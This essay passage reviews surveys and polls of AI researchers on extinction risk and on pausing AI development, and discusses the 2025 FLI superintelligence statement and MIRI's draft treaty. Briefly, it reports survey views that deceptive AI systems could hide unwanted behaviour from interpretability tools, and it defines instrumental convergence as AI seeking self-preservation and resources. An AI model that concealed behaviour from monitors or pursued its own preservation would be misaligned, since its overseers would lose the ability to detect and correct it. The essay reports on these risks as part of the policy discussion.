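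Gizmodo's mention of uncontrollable AI is also unfortunate because AI Impacts had asked a different group of respondents specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question, but the extra detail doubled the median, apparently by making the danger easier to imagine. Most respondents were probably giving a rough impression rather than the output of a model, so small differences between these percentages don't mean much.

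Scientific American criticized the survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). It noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Researchers it quoted objected to the framing, saying that questions about doom lead people to think about doom. Grace replied that it was worth doing at least one survey to find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

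O'Donovan and colleagues later made a similar criticism. They noted that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They also argued that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters with privileged knowledge and hides how unsure they are.

Grace gave a longer defence in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction. One was about the overall long-term effects of advanced AI and included "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" among several possibilities. The median answer was 5% on three questions and 10% on the other. Grace concludes that the typical researcher puts at least a 5% chance on something like extinction, however the question is worded.

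This is fairly good evidence that the result didn't come from one loaded question. The question about overall effects also let people put as much probability as they liked on good outcomes. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes on that question was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar but not identical question, so the exact figure depends on who asks and how, but it doesn't fall to zero.

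The survey's funding is a reason to read its questions carefully, as is the help Grace and colleagues acknowledge from Tegmark and Hendrycks, among many others. Neither is evidence that the 2,778 respondents misreported their views. Who is asked can affect the results far more than how the question is worded. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question before anyone had spoken, the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience differed from AI Impacts' respondents in other ways too, and answered at least two years later, but most of the gap between the two groups' answers probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

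The UCL team left a blank space under the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" to avoid suggesting any particular danger. They sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, and existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The team announced the result in an article for Responsible AI UK, under a headline asking whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat. Their answer was "our survey suggests not".

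That headline goes as far beyond its data as Gizmodo's did. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came to only 10.6%, and jobs came to 7.1%, so the same reasoning would imply that AI researchers aren't concerned about unemployment. The 3.4% also leaves out answers that the team filed separately under alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 12%, which is still a small minority but larger than any single category on the list.

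UCL's survey asked respondents to write in their greatest worry, so it didn't measure what else worried them. When AI Impacts asked about eleven worrying scenarios separately, at least a third of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern. A researcher who put the risk of extinction at 5% in October 2023 could have answered "misinformation" to UCL's question the following summer without having changed their mind.

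## Surveys of AI safety researchers themselves

More than 60% of the alignment researchers who answered a 2024 survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A few months earlier, only about a third of the machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' survey had wanted slower progress. The alignment survey is the most direct evidence so far of what safety researchers think about slowing down, but about 125 people answered it, and nearly all of them found it on one website. The other surveys of safety researchers were even smaller, and either had no question about a pause or had one that applied only under a stated condition.

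### Support for "pausing or dramatically slowing"

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, ran the survey in early 2024. It recruited virtually all respondents by posting on LessWrong and asking people to fill in a Google form, according to *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). The company offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent.

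Much of the questionnaire measured personality and moral values. In the last part, respondents rated statements about alignment on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Over 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", a result Berg and colleagues reported under the heading "Alignment researchers support a pause".

That heading leaves out half of the statement. A researcher who wants companies to spend three years on work they could finish in one would have agreed with the full statement, and so would a researcher who wants all training to stop tomorrow. The result therefore can't show how many safety researchers agree with PauseAI.

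The statement also doesn't specify which companies or countries would slow down, for how long, or whether a government would enforce it. Some respondents may have pictured a worldwide treaty, and others a voluntary slowdown by a few American companies. Hassabis' objection to the 2023 letter, that only the signatories would have stopped, is a good argument against a voluntary slowdown but a much weaker one against a treaty.

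Berg and colleagues noticed part of this problem and suggested studying how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause, since many respondents seemed to care about both liberty and existential risk. When they tried to predict people's answers to the pause statement from their personality and values, the score for valuing liberty was the most useful. Their method, a random forest, ranks how useful each score is but doesn't show whether a high score makes agreement more or less likely, so it is only a guess that people who value liberty highly were less keen on a pause.

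Respondents' other answers help explain why so many wanted to slow down. They generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment before somebody built AGI. Most did not expect AGI within five years, so they were not just reacting to a belief that it was close.

Respondents also mostly rejected the statement that nobody should do alignment research that has some chance of advancing AI capabilities. So at least some of them must have wanted AI to slow down while accepting work that might speed it up a little. Berg and colleagues' explanation is that respondents thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would hardly add to the speed. Someone can also consistently want everybody to slow down while seeing little point in doing so alone.

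These answers are nearly three years old. When respondents said what they "currently" supported, they were thinking of the models of early 2024, and companies have since released far more capable ones.

### How far to trust a sample of 125

Even a random sample of 125 people would give only a rough figure. The standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people. With p = 0.6 and n = 125, the standard error is 0.044, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 9 percentage points in either direction. If AE Studio had drawn 125 names at random from a complete list of alignment researchers and all of them had replied, the true level of support would probably be between 51% and 69%.

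The number of eligible respondents may have been a little smaller than 125. The donations that Berg and colleagues list total $3,720, or 93 payments of $40. Perhaps some of the 125 did not qualify or did not choose an organisation. With 93 people, the margin of error would be 10 points.

But the sample was not random, and the formula does not account for errors that come from who chose to take part. Suppose that supporters of slowing down were twice as likely as everyone else to see the post and fill in the form. A survey result of 60% would then mean that only 43% of the field supported slowing down. If opponents were twice as likely to respond, the true figure would be 75%. Recruitment error could easily be larger than the sampling error, and collecting more answers in the same way would not reduce it.

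The recruitment more likely raised the figure than lowered it. Yudkowsky published many of his arguments on LessWrong, and safety researchers who read it regularly are probably more worried than those who don't. Respondents were also fairly junior. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, as well as training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp. Neither Google DeepMind nor MIRI appears on the list, though respondents could choose not to name their employer.

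According to AE Studio's companion survey of effective altruists, people in the movement saw AI risk as a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* objected that in much larger samples, global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare well behind both. Although this disagreement isn't about a pause, it shows the risk of inferring a whole community's views from a small group of volunteers.

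Still, the gap between alignment researchers and the wider field is probably real. If support among alignment researchers were actually 35%, the share of machine-learning researchers who preferred slower progress, supporters would have to have been nearly three times as likely as others to respond to AE Studio. That could have happened, but it seems unlikely for a survey posted on a forum that most alignment researchers know. The AE Studio statement was also stronger, since it specified a "dramatic" slowdown, and very few of AI Impacts' respondents had chosen "much slower". The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but their wording alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

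### When to build AGI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the timing of AGI rather than the speed of development. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge. Field was a member of the fellowship, which also funded the study.

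Respondents chose one of four positions on when "we should build AGI": never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or as fast as possible. The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

This result seems clearer than AE Studio's because the options exclude one another, but "eventually" is still compatible with several policies. It rules out the permanent ban that Stop AI wants, but a respondent could choose it and still agree with MIRI that development should stop until somebody solves alignment. Choosing it also doesn't imply support for a pause now. Field set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. In 2024, when the survey seems to have taken place, a respondent could have been happy to let companies train their next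 model and still have wanted AGI to wait.

This result is based on very few safety researchers, probably eight. Field reports respondents' careers only as percentages: 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% other. These can't be percentages of all 111 respondents, because ten people would be 9.0% and eleven would be 9.9%. They do match 86 answers split into 57, 14, 8 and 7. That total is plausible, since Field says 87 people reached the final third of the questionnaire.

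Field also reports the average rating each group gave to nine statements. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals, such as 1.86 (13/7) and 4.29 (30/7), so about seven of them seem to have rated the statements.

With eight respondents, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 percentage points. If six of the eight chose "eventually, but not soon", the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 97%, even if Field had picked them at random from all AI safety researchers. But most were fellows of one programme, who had probably read much of the same material and discussed it with each other. The result is little more than anecdotal, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of AI safety researchers.

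On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. They also gave a much lower rating to the claim that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" (1.86, against 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for industry), and they were the only group that leaned towards thinking existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. Some of the disagreement about policy may therefore come from different forecasts, since people who think AGI is far away have little reason to want to delay it.

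Field suggests that many researchers are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Respondents who had never heard of ideas such as instrumental convergence (the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves and gain resources) tended to be less worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about such ideas, so the worry could easily come first. Field also had participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions changed only slightly, and the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from reading the literature for years, but the experiment does not support the idea that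 sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

### Pausing when a model looks dangerous

Experts agree much more widely on a conditional pause. In spring 2023, about a month after FLI published its pause letter, the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). It invited 92 people it considered leading experts, and 51 replied. Of these, 25 worked at AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

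One of the fifty statements was "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Of the 51 respondents, 38 strongly agreed, 9 somewhat agreed, 2 were neutral and 2 disagreed, so 92% agreed.

This survey's weakness, unlike AE Studio's, is that its organisers chose whom to invite, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. But more than half of those invited replied. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had rejected the statement, 47 of the 92 invited, or 51%, would have supported it. The main doubt is whether these 92 people represent the field. They included researchers in policy and law as well as technical researchers. Of the 33 who let the organisers publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and nobody listed OpenAI.

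The wording made it easy to agree. Hardly anyone would want a company to keep developing a model after finding "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities, because the word practically means dangerous enough to stop. Two respondents could both strongly agree even if one thought GPT-4 was already that dangerous and the other expected no model to be for decades. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. They also note that it remained unclear exactly what labs should do after finding such a capability, or whether several labs could coordinate a pause.

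Support was lower for practices that would restrain companies before anyone had found a danger:

| What AGI labs should do, according to the statement | Agree | Disagree | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 4% | 51 |
| Increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually | 80% | 4% | 51 |
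| Register large training runs in advance with a state body | 78% | 10% | 51 |
| Notify a state body before deploying powerful models | 73% | 10% | 51 |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 57% | 16% | 37 |

The last statement is the closest to slowing down now, and it met with more disagreement than any other in the survey. A majority still supported it, but support depended a good deal on whether someone had to find a danger before a company was obliged to hold back. The survey contained no statement about stopping unconditionally. Respondents suggested fifty practices they thought were missing, including limits on model size and being ready to stop a training run that looks risky, but none of the fifty was an outright halt.

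Lab employees supported pausing less than the other respondents did, though with such small groups the difference was not statistically significant. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave the statement an average of 1.36, while academics and people from civil society both gave it 1.91. The averages of these two groups are so high that all of their members must have agreed, so the two people who disagreed probably worked at labs. Yet across all fifty statements, lab employees agreed more than the others did, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. They were also the least supportive of notifying a state body before deployment, with an average of 0.5 against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. Lab employees seem to have liked safety practices in general but had more doubts about some of those under which a danger or a government could interrupt their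 work. They might have been protecting their employers, or they might have had a better idea of how hard a pause would be to carry out, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons.

### What leaders in the field want more of

The most recent survey of senior people in AI safety dates from February 2026. The respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The question covered all causes, not just AI, and several respondents said that people could lose control of the future without the outcome being bad.

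The organisers then asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three of fourteen. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest, followed by US-China relations. Only 15%, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

This result is striking because most outsiders associate the field with technical work. Many leading figures in AI safety apparently think campaigning is a better use of additional money than more technical research, which makes researchers less distinct from advocates. The result doesn't mean that respondents thought technical research was useless. The question was about where *more* money and people would help, and someone might leave out technical research because it already had plenty of both.

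The survey doesn't show what policies respondents wanted more advocacy for. Someone who wanted transparency laws and someone who wanted a worldwide moratorium could both have ticked "advocacy", and the survey had no direct question about a pause. One respondent commented that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should have been a separate category and deserved much more effort, but we can't estimate from one comment how many others agreed.

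Respondents also rated whether several kinds of risk should get more or fewer resources. They agreed most about the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. For takeover by misaligned AI systems, the average leaned very slightly towards fewer resources, mainly because of the respondents who expected AGI after 2032. MIRI and PauseAI campaign chiefly about losing control to AI systems. A leader who worries more about a dictator with AI than about losing control might want quite different laws, and might even fear that a pause with strong enforcement would concentrate power.

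Several people objected to treating the survey as the view of the field's leaders. One critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas and had given them memos by prominent people who held them. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that an event about existential risk would naturally invite people who worry about it.

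Another critic listed five groups that such an event might under-represent, including the people around MIRI, those around PauseAI, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five had decent representation. The objection is fair, but the direction of the bias is unclear, since more guests from MIRI and PauseAI would presumably have raised the estimates of risk and the support for a halt, while more academics would probably have lowered both.

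### The alignment polls of summer 2026

A newer set of polls was better designed to separate researchers from interested members of the public, but it covered a different subject. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, published the first round in June 2026. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), readers of the Effective Altruism Forum rated statements about topics such as training methods, animals and the possible suffering of AI systems.

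For the second round, CaML first put its statements privately to a panel of researchers, then opened them to anyone on the forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares the 14 panel members' answers with 1,444 public votes on 15 statements, or about 96 votes per statement. It reports no results about a pause.

The comparison does show how much the results depend on who is on the panel. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 (disagree) to +5 (agree), the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum voters averaged −1.2. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panel members seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, which nobody would say of alignment researchers in general. CaML accepted the criticism and described most of its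 panel as focused on s-risks. The panel's answers to a question about a pause would have been just as hard to generalise.

Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's inner workings. The panel was divided, with an average of only +0.4, and one member thought the tools would work if developers took reasonable precautions. A conditional pause that begins when somebody detects a dangerous capability is of little use if the model can hide that capability. Two researchers could therefore both support Schuett and colleagues' statement even if one considered such a pause a real safeguard and the other expected that nothing would ever trigger it.

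Respondents also had trouble with the wording. One told CaML that his second-round answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, because he could see "post-AGI" as already here or never coming. Another had to change an answer considerably after learning from a comment what CaML had meant. These respondents were on a forum where they could ask the organisers for an explanation. AE Studio's respondents had only a form, and no one knows how many different ways they interpreted "pausing".

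### Questions nobody has asked

No published survey appears to have asked safety researchers to choose between a pause, an indefinite halt, a ban on superintelligence and a slower pace. The figure Sandle reported for AI researchers in general doesn't separate slowing from stopping either.

Surveys also need to separate what people want from what they think is possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a discussion at that year's World Economic Forum in which the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. They could honestly have agreed with AE Studio's statement and still opposed most actual pause proposals. A better survey would describe a specific agreement, including which countries had joined and how they would check each other's compliance, and ask separately whether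 respondents would support it and whether they thought it could happen.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying experts in the United States and China on what the risks are and how best to deal with each, as a first step towards agreeing on when development could safely continue. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first. The answers would still be useful, because every survey described here was in English and reached mostly people in Western institutions or online communities, while the argument against a pause often depends on what Chinese developers would do.

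Surveys have also not tested what researchers would give up to slow AI down. The May 2026 proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests asking employees of the leading labs whether they would sign a conditional pledge. Signatories would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues at each of the other labs promised the same. The proposal leaves open how many months and how many colleagues, and the survey would show whether employees would accept any version and what stood in the way. This would test how strongly people feel much better than asking whether they agree with a statement, which carries no risk, because employees who stopped work could lose their jobs and, in the United States, possibly their visas. The survey would also be difficult to run, because the organisers would have to confirm where people worked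 without their employers finding out.

A low number of signatures would be hard to interpret, though, because researchers who refused the pledge might still vote for a law that stopped everyone. Some think their own work makes AI safer, or that a walkout would only help less careful companies catch up.

Nobody seems to have asked safety researchers and public advocates the same questions, and the advocates' views are known mostly from campaign documents. If PauseAI's volunteers answered AE Studio's questionnaire, nearly all of them would presumably support pausing or dramatically slowing AI. But they might disagree almost as much as the researchers do about how long a pause should last, what conditions should end it and how likely it is to happen.

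## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, FLI called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until people know how to build it safely and want it built. Its pause letter, two and a half years earlier, had asked companies to go six months without training more powerful models. The new demand is stronger because it has no fixed end date, but weaker because companies could keep training and selling ordinary models in the meantime.

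### The statement and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a short introduction and a thirty-word sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Development would remain prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement does not specify who would impose the ban, how to measure consensus or public support, or how close to superintelligence a company could come before it had to stop.

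FLI left these questions open on purpose. Tegmark argued that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that experts can work out the wording once the political will exists. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people had already seen child labour, while a company might not know it was about to build a superintelligence until it had done so.

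The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter but signed this statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he complains that critics have used that letter for years to mock anyone who worries about future AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause. He thinks the new text asks for much less. As he reads it, a company may do as it likes unless its next step has a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. The statement's loudest critics don't expect that to happen for years, so by their own forecasts a sensible ban would hardly affect anyone yet. People who expect superintelligence soon would expect the ban to take effect soon too.

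The call had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Pope's adviser on AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The list is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but the total can't show what safety researchers think because it counts them together with everyone else.

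### Safety researchers who signed

Bengio, Hinton and Russell are among the first signatories listed. Several people who work full-time on AI risk also signed, and their reasons differ considerably.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the statement "basically common sense" and noted that it was not a detailed policy proposal. Jeffrey Ladish thought it would be insane for companies to develop superintelligence under intense competition and with so little understanding of it. Bengio wanted scientists to find out how to design systems that cannot harm people, and wanted the public to have a much stronger say.

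Signatories can add an explanation of up to 600 characters, and the LessWrong post *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* quotes several. Nate Soares of MIRI called the race to superintelligence "suicidal" but disliked the text's implication that the public should have a veto over progress, although he thought it was right to object to this race. A signatory named Tsvi had the opposite worry, that the two conditions made it sound as if building superhuman AI would be fine given some consensus and some public support. Tsvi thought it would be too dangerous even in many of those cases. Both signed anyway, and Soares said he would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

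### Safety researchers who declined

Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. The most detailed refusal by a researcher came from someone at OpenAI, whom other commenters addressed as Boaz, in the discussion under Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He agreed that AI needs thoughtful regulation, but he found the statement vague and expected it to lead to bad laws, because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. He also feared that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which he considered terrible for safety.

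Another commenter had signed the 2023 extinction statement and would happily have signed this one without its second condition. After decades in California, which often puts questions to a popular vote, this person did not trust polls or votes with a critical decision, and listed good things the public had at first opposed, such as seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine. Soares had a similar reservation but signed anyway.

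Some people also did not sign for reasons unrelated to the statement's content. Tegmark reported that an employee of a top AI company would have signed but feared for his career, and Tegmark offered to withhold people's names until an agreed number of their colleagues had signed. Boaz replied that nobody at OpenAI would suffer for signing, and that as far as he knew, colleagues who had supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had faced no pushback. Other commenters pointed out that he could not promise this for future managers or employers.

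*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, co-written by the LessWrong user Ishual, describes similar hesitation over a different statement in favour of a ban. The statement's organisers circulated it privately among people who had done technical safety research, mostly outside the leading companies. Some agreed with it but would not sign because they found a term ambiguous, preferred their own wording, or wanted it to mention their particular concern. Others did not consider themselves experts, felt that policy was outside their field, or wanted to save the safety community's "limited political capital" for a crisis. Some also objected that they couldn't support a permanent ban, or that the text had no mechanism for lifting one. FLI's two conditions address both of these objections but, as Tsvi's note shows, also put off people who want a stricter ban.

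Ishual's post gives no numbers, so it can't show how many researchers privately favour a ban, but it does mean that signature counts will understate their support. However, the organisers heard these reasons while trying to persuade people to sign, and "I agree, but the wording is off" can also be a polite way to refuse.

### The book and the proposed treaty

A month before FLI's statement, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for the worldwide stop that Yudkowsky had demanded in TIME in 2023. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

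The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and in November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a similar but longer proposal. Scher and colleagues present the proposal as an example of how the prohibition in FLI's statement could work in practice. It is much stricter than the version Mowshowitz had in mind.

The proposal limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train a model:

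| Size of the training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 about thirty models had been. The ban would start at less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, whereas FLI's 2023 letter would have allowed models up to GPT-4's level. The treaty's authorities could permit larger training runs for narrow purposes such as medicine.

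To check compliance, governments would track the chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. The draft treaty puts an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full capacity, and about four years at a more realistic 50% utilisation. Someone cheating with a permitted number of chips would therefore make very slow progress. The book suggests a stricter limit of eight chips. In an answer headed *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this would hamper a few people's projects, but they would rather set the limit too low than too high.

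The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on work on more efficient AI chips. The reason for the ban is that, according to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run 243 (3⁵) times larger does today, which is more than twenty times the level that GPT-4 was the first to pass. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be enough to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

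The United States and China would run the system together, and each could veto its decisions. MIRI's summary adds short-notice inspections and penalties ranging from sanctions to, if other methods fail, cyberattacks or military strikes on a site where someone is building superintelligence.

The halt has no fixed length, but Scher and colleagues write that it could last for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse. They don't include strong public support, which FLI requires. Members would review the agreement every three years, and any country could leave with twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

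Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring. They also say that no government is ready to sign. Their plan starts with steps as small as a joint American and Chinese promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, so MIRI as an organisation is more willing to work on partial measures than Yudkowsky's "consolation prize" remark suggests.

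Signing FLI's one-sentence statement does not mean endorsing any of this. Mowshowitz's reading would still allow developers to train the next ordinary model, while MIRI's would make training it illegal.

### Tegmark's two camps

On the day FLI released the statement, Tegmark wrote that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A, in his description, wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will inevitably build superintelligence, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B refuses to race. He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines. Both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and he thought the new one "conveniently separates" them.

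Some readers found the distinction useful and placed themselves in one camp or the other, but many of those who replied did not fit either. One was annoyed that Tegmark had overlooked people who want strong global coordination but also want to prepare for a rushed world without it, and who don't think a relatively responsible company should stop alone. A member of PauseAI pointed out that an Anthropic employee who takes the company's own pessimistic scenario seriously could reasonably sign the statement. Boaz did not fit either camp because he rejected the statement but still wanted regulation.

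*Plan 1 and Plan 2* is a longer reply by an alignment researcher who was moving into work on international coordination. It replaces the two camps with two plans that are compatible, since a person can work on one and want the other to succeed. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well if the race continues. The post argues that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who have more faith in it could do more good by funding Plan 1. It also warns that asking people to pick a side would push moderate researchers closer to those who actually want to race.

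Tegmark's defenders were suspicious of this middle ground. One called it "fake", arguing that most people who claim to support both plans end up helping the race when they decide whom to fund or hire. Another commenter countered that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, pays for technical safety research as well as public education and work on international agreements. Neither had systematic evidence, and the first admitted they were not very confident.

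### Two forum polls

In two small polls from 2025, forum readers said how far they would speed up or slow down AI. Both polls used the same list of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI.

About 30 people voted in the LessWrong version, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, where readers could agree or disagree with each position separately. Pausing now "if it is done globally" had the strongest support, while a pause by one country alone had almost none. Voters also supported slowing progress to a very low rate, or pausing after a major disaster or once AI greatly speeds up AI research. They were lukewarm about shutting AI down for decades and strongly opposed to never building AGI.

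On the Effective Altruism Forum, 39 people each chose one point on the scale. The vote counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Position | Share | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate in a safer American lab | 5% | 2 |

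Only the last two voters clearly belong in Camp A, and the first fifteen clearly belong in Camp B. The 22 in between are hard to place, partly because "other regulation" covers everything from companies' own scaling policies to a ban on large training runs. The LessWrong result is an even bigger problem for Tegmark's scheme, because many of those voters would stop if everyone stopped but would not want their own country to stop alone. Which camp they seem to belong to therefore depends on what they expect other countries to do.

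A second question on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 27 votes. Roughly 70% of voters thought it acceptable to work at an AI company, and about half of those accepted work on making models more capable. Unless the two questions drew very different voters, at least a few people wanted a pause now and also thought such a job acceptable.

The polls had very small samples of people who happened to see a post, and nobody checked how many were safety researchers. Even with a random sample of 39, the 38% figure for those who wanted a pause now or no AGI ever would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points. The polls can show that the middle positions have some supporters, but not how many safety researchers hold them.

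### The organisers' poll of the public

The headline comparison in FLI's poll was 64% to 5%. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the text respondents read first. The text described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and gave examples, such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. Respondents also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The survey asked about both the benefits and the risks. This approach was much fairer than YouGov's 2023 question, which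 described only the case for a pause.

The 64% combines two answers that Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The first answer is stricter than FLI's statement, and the second roughly matches the statement's scientific condition.

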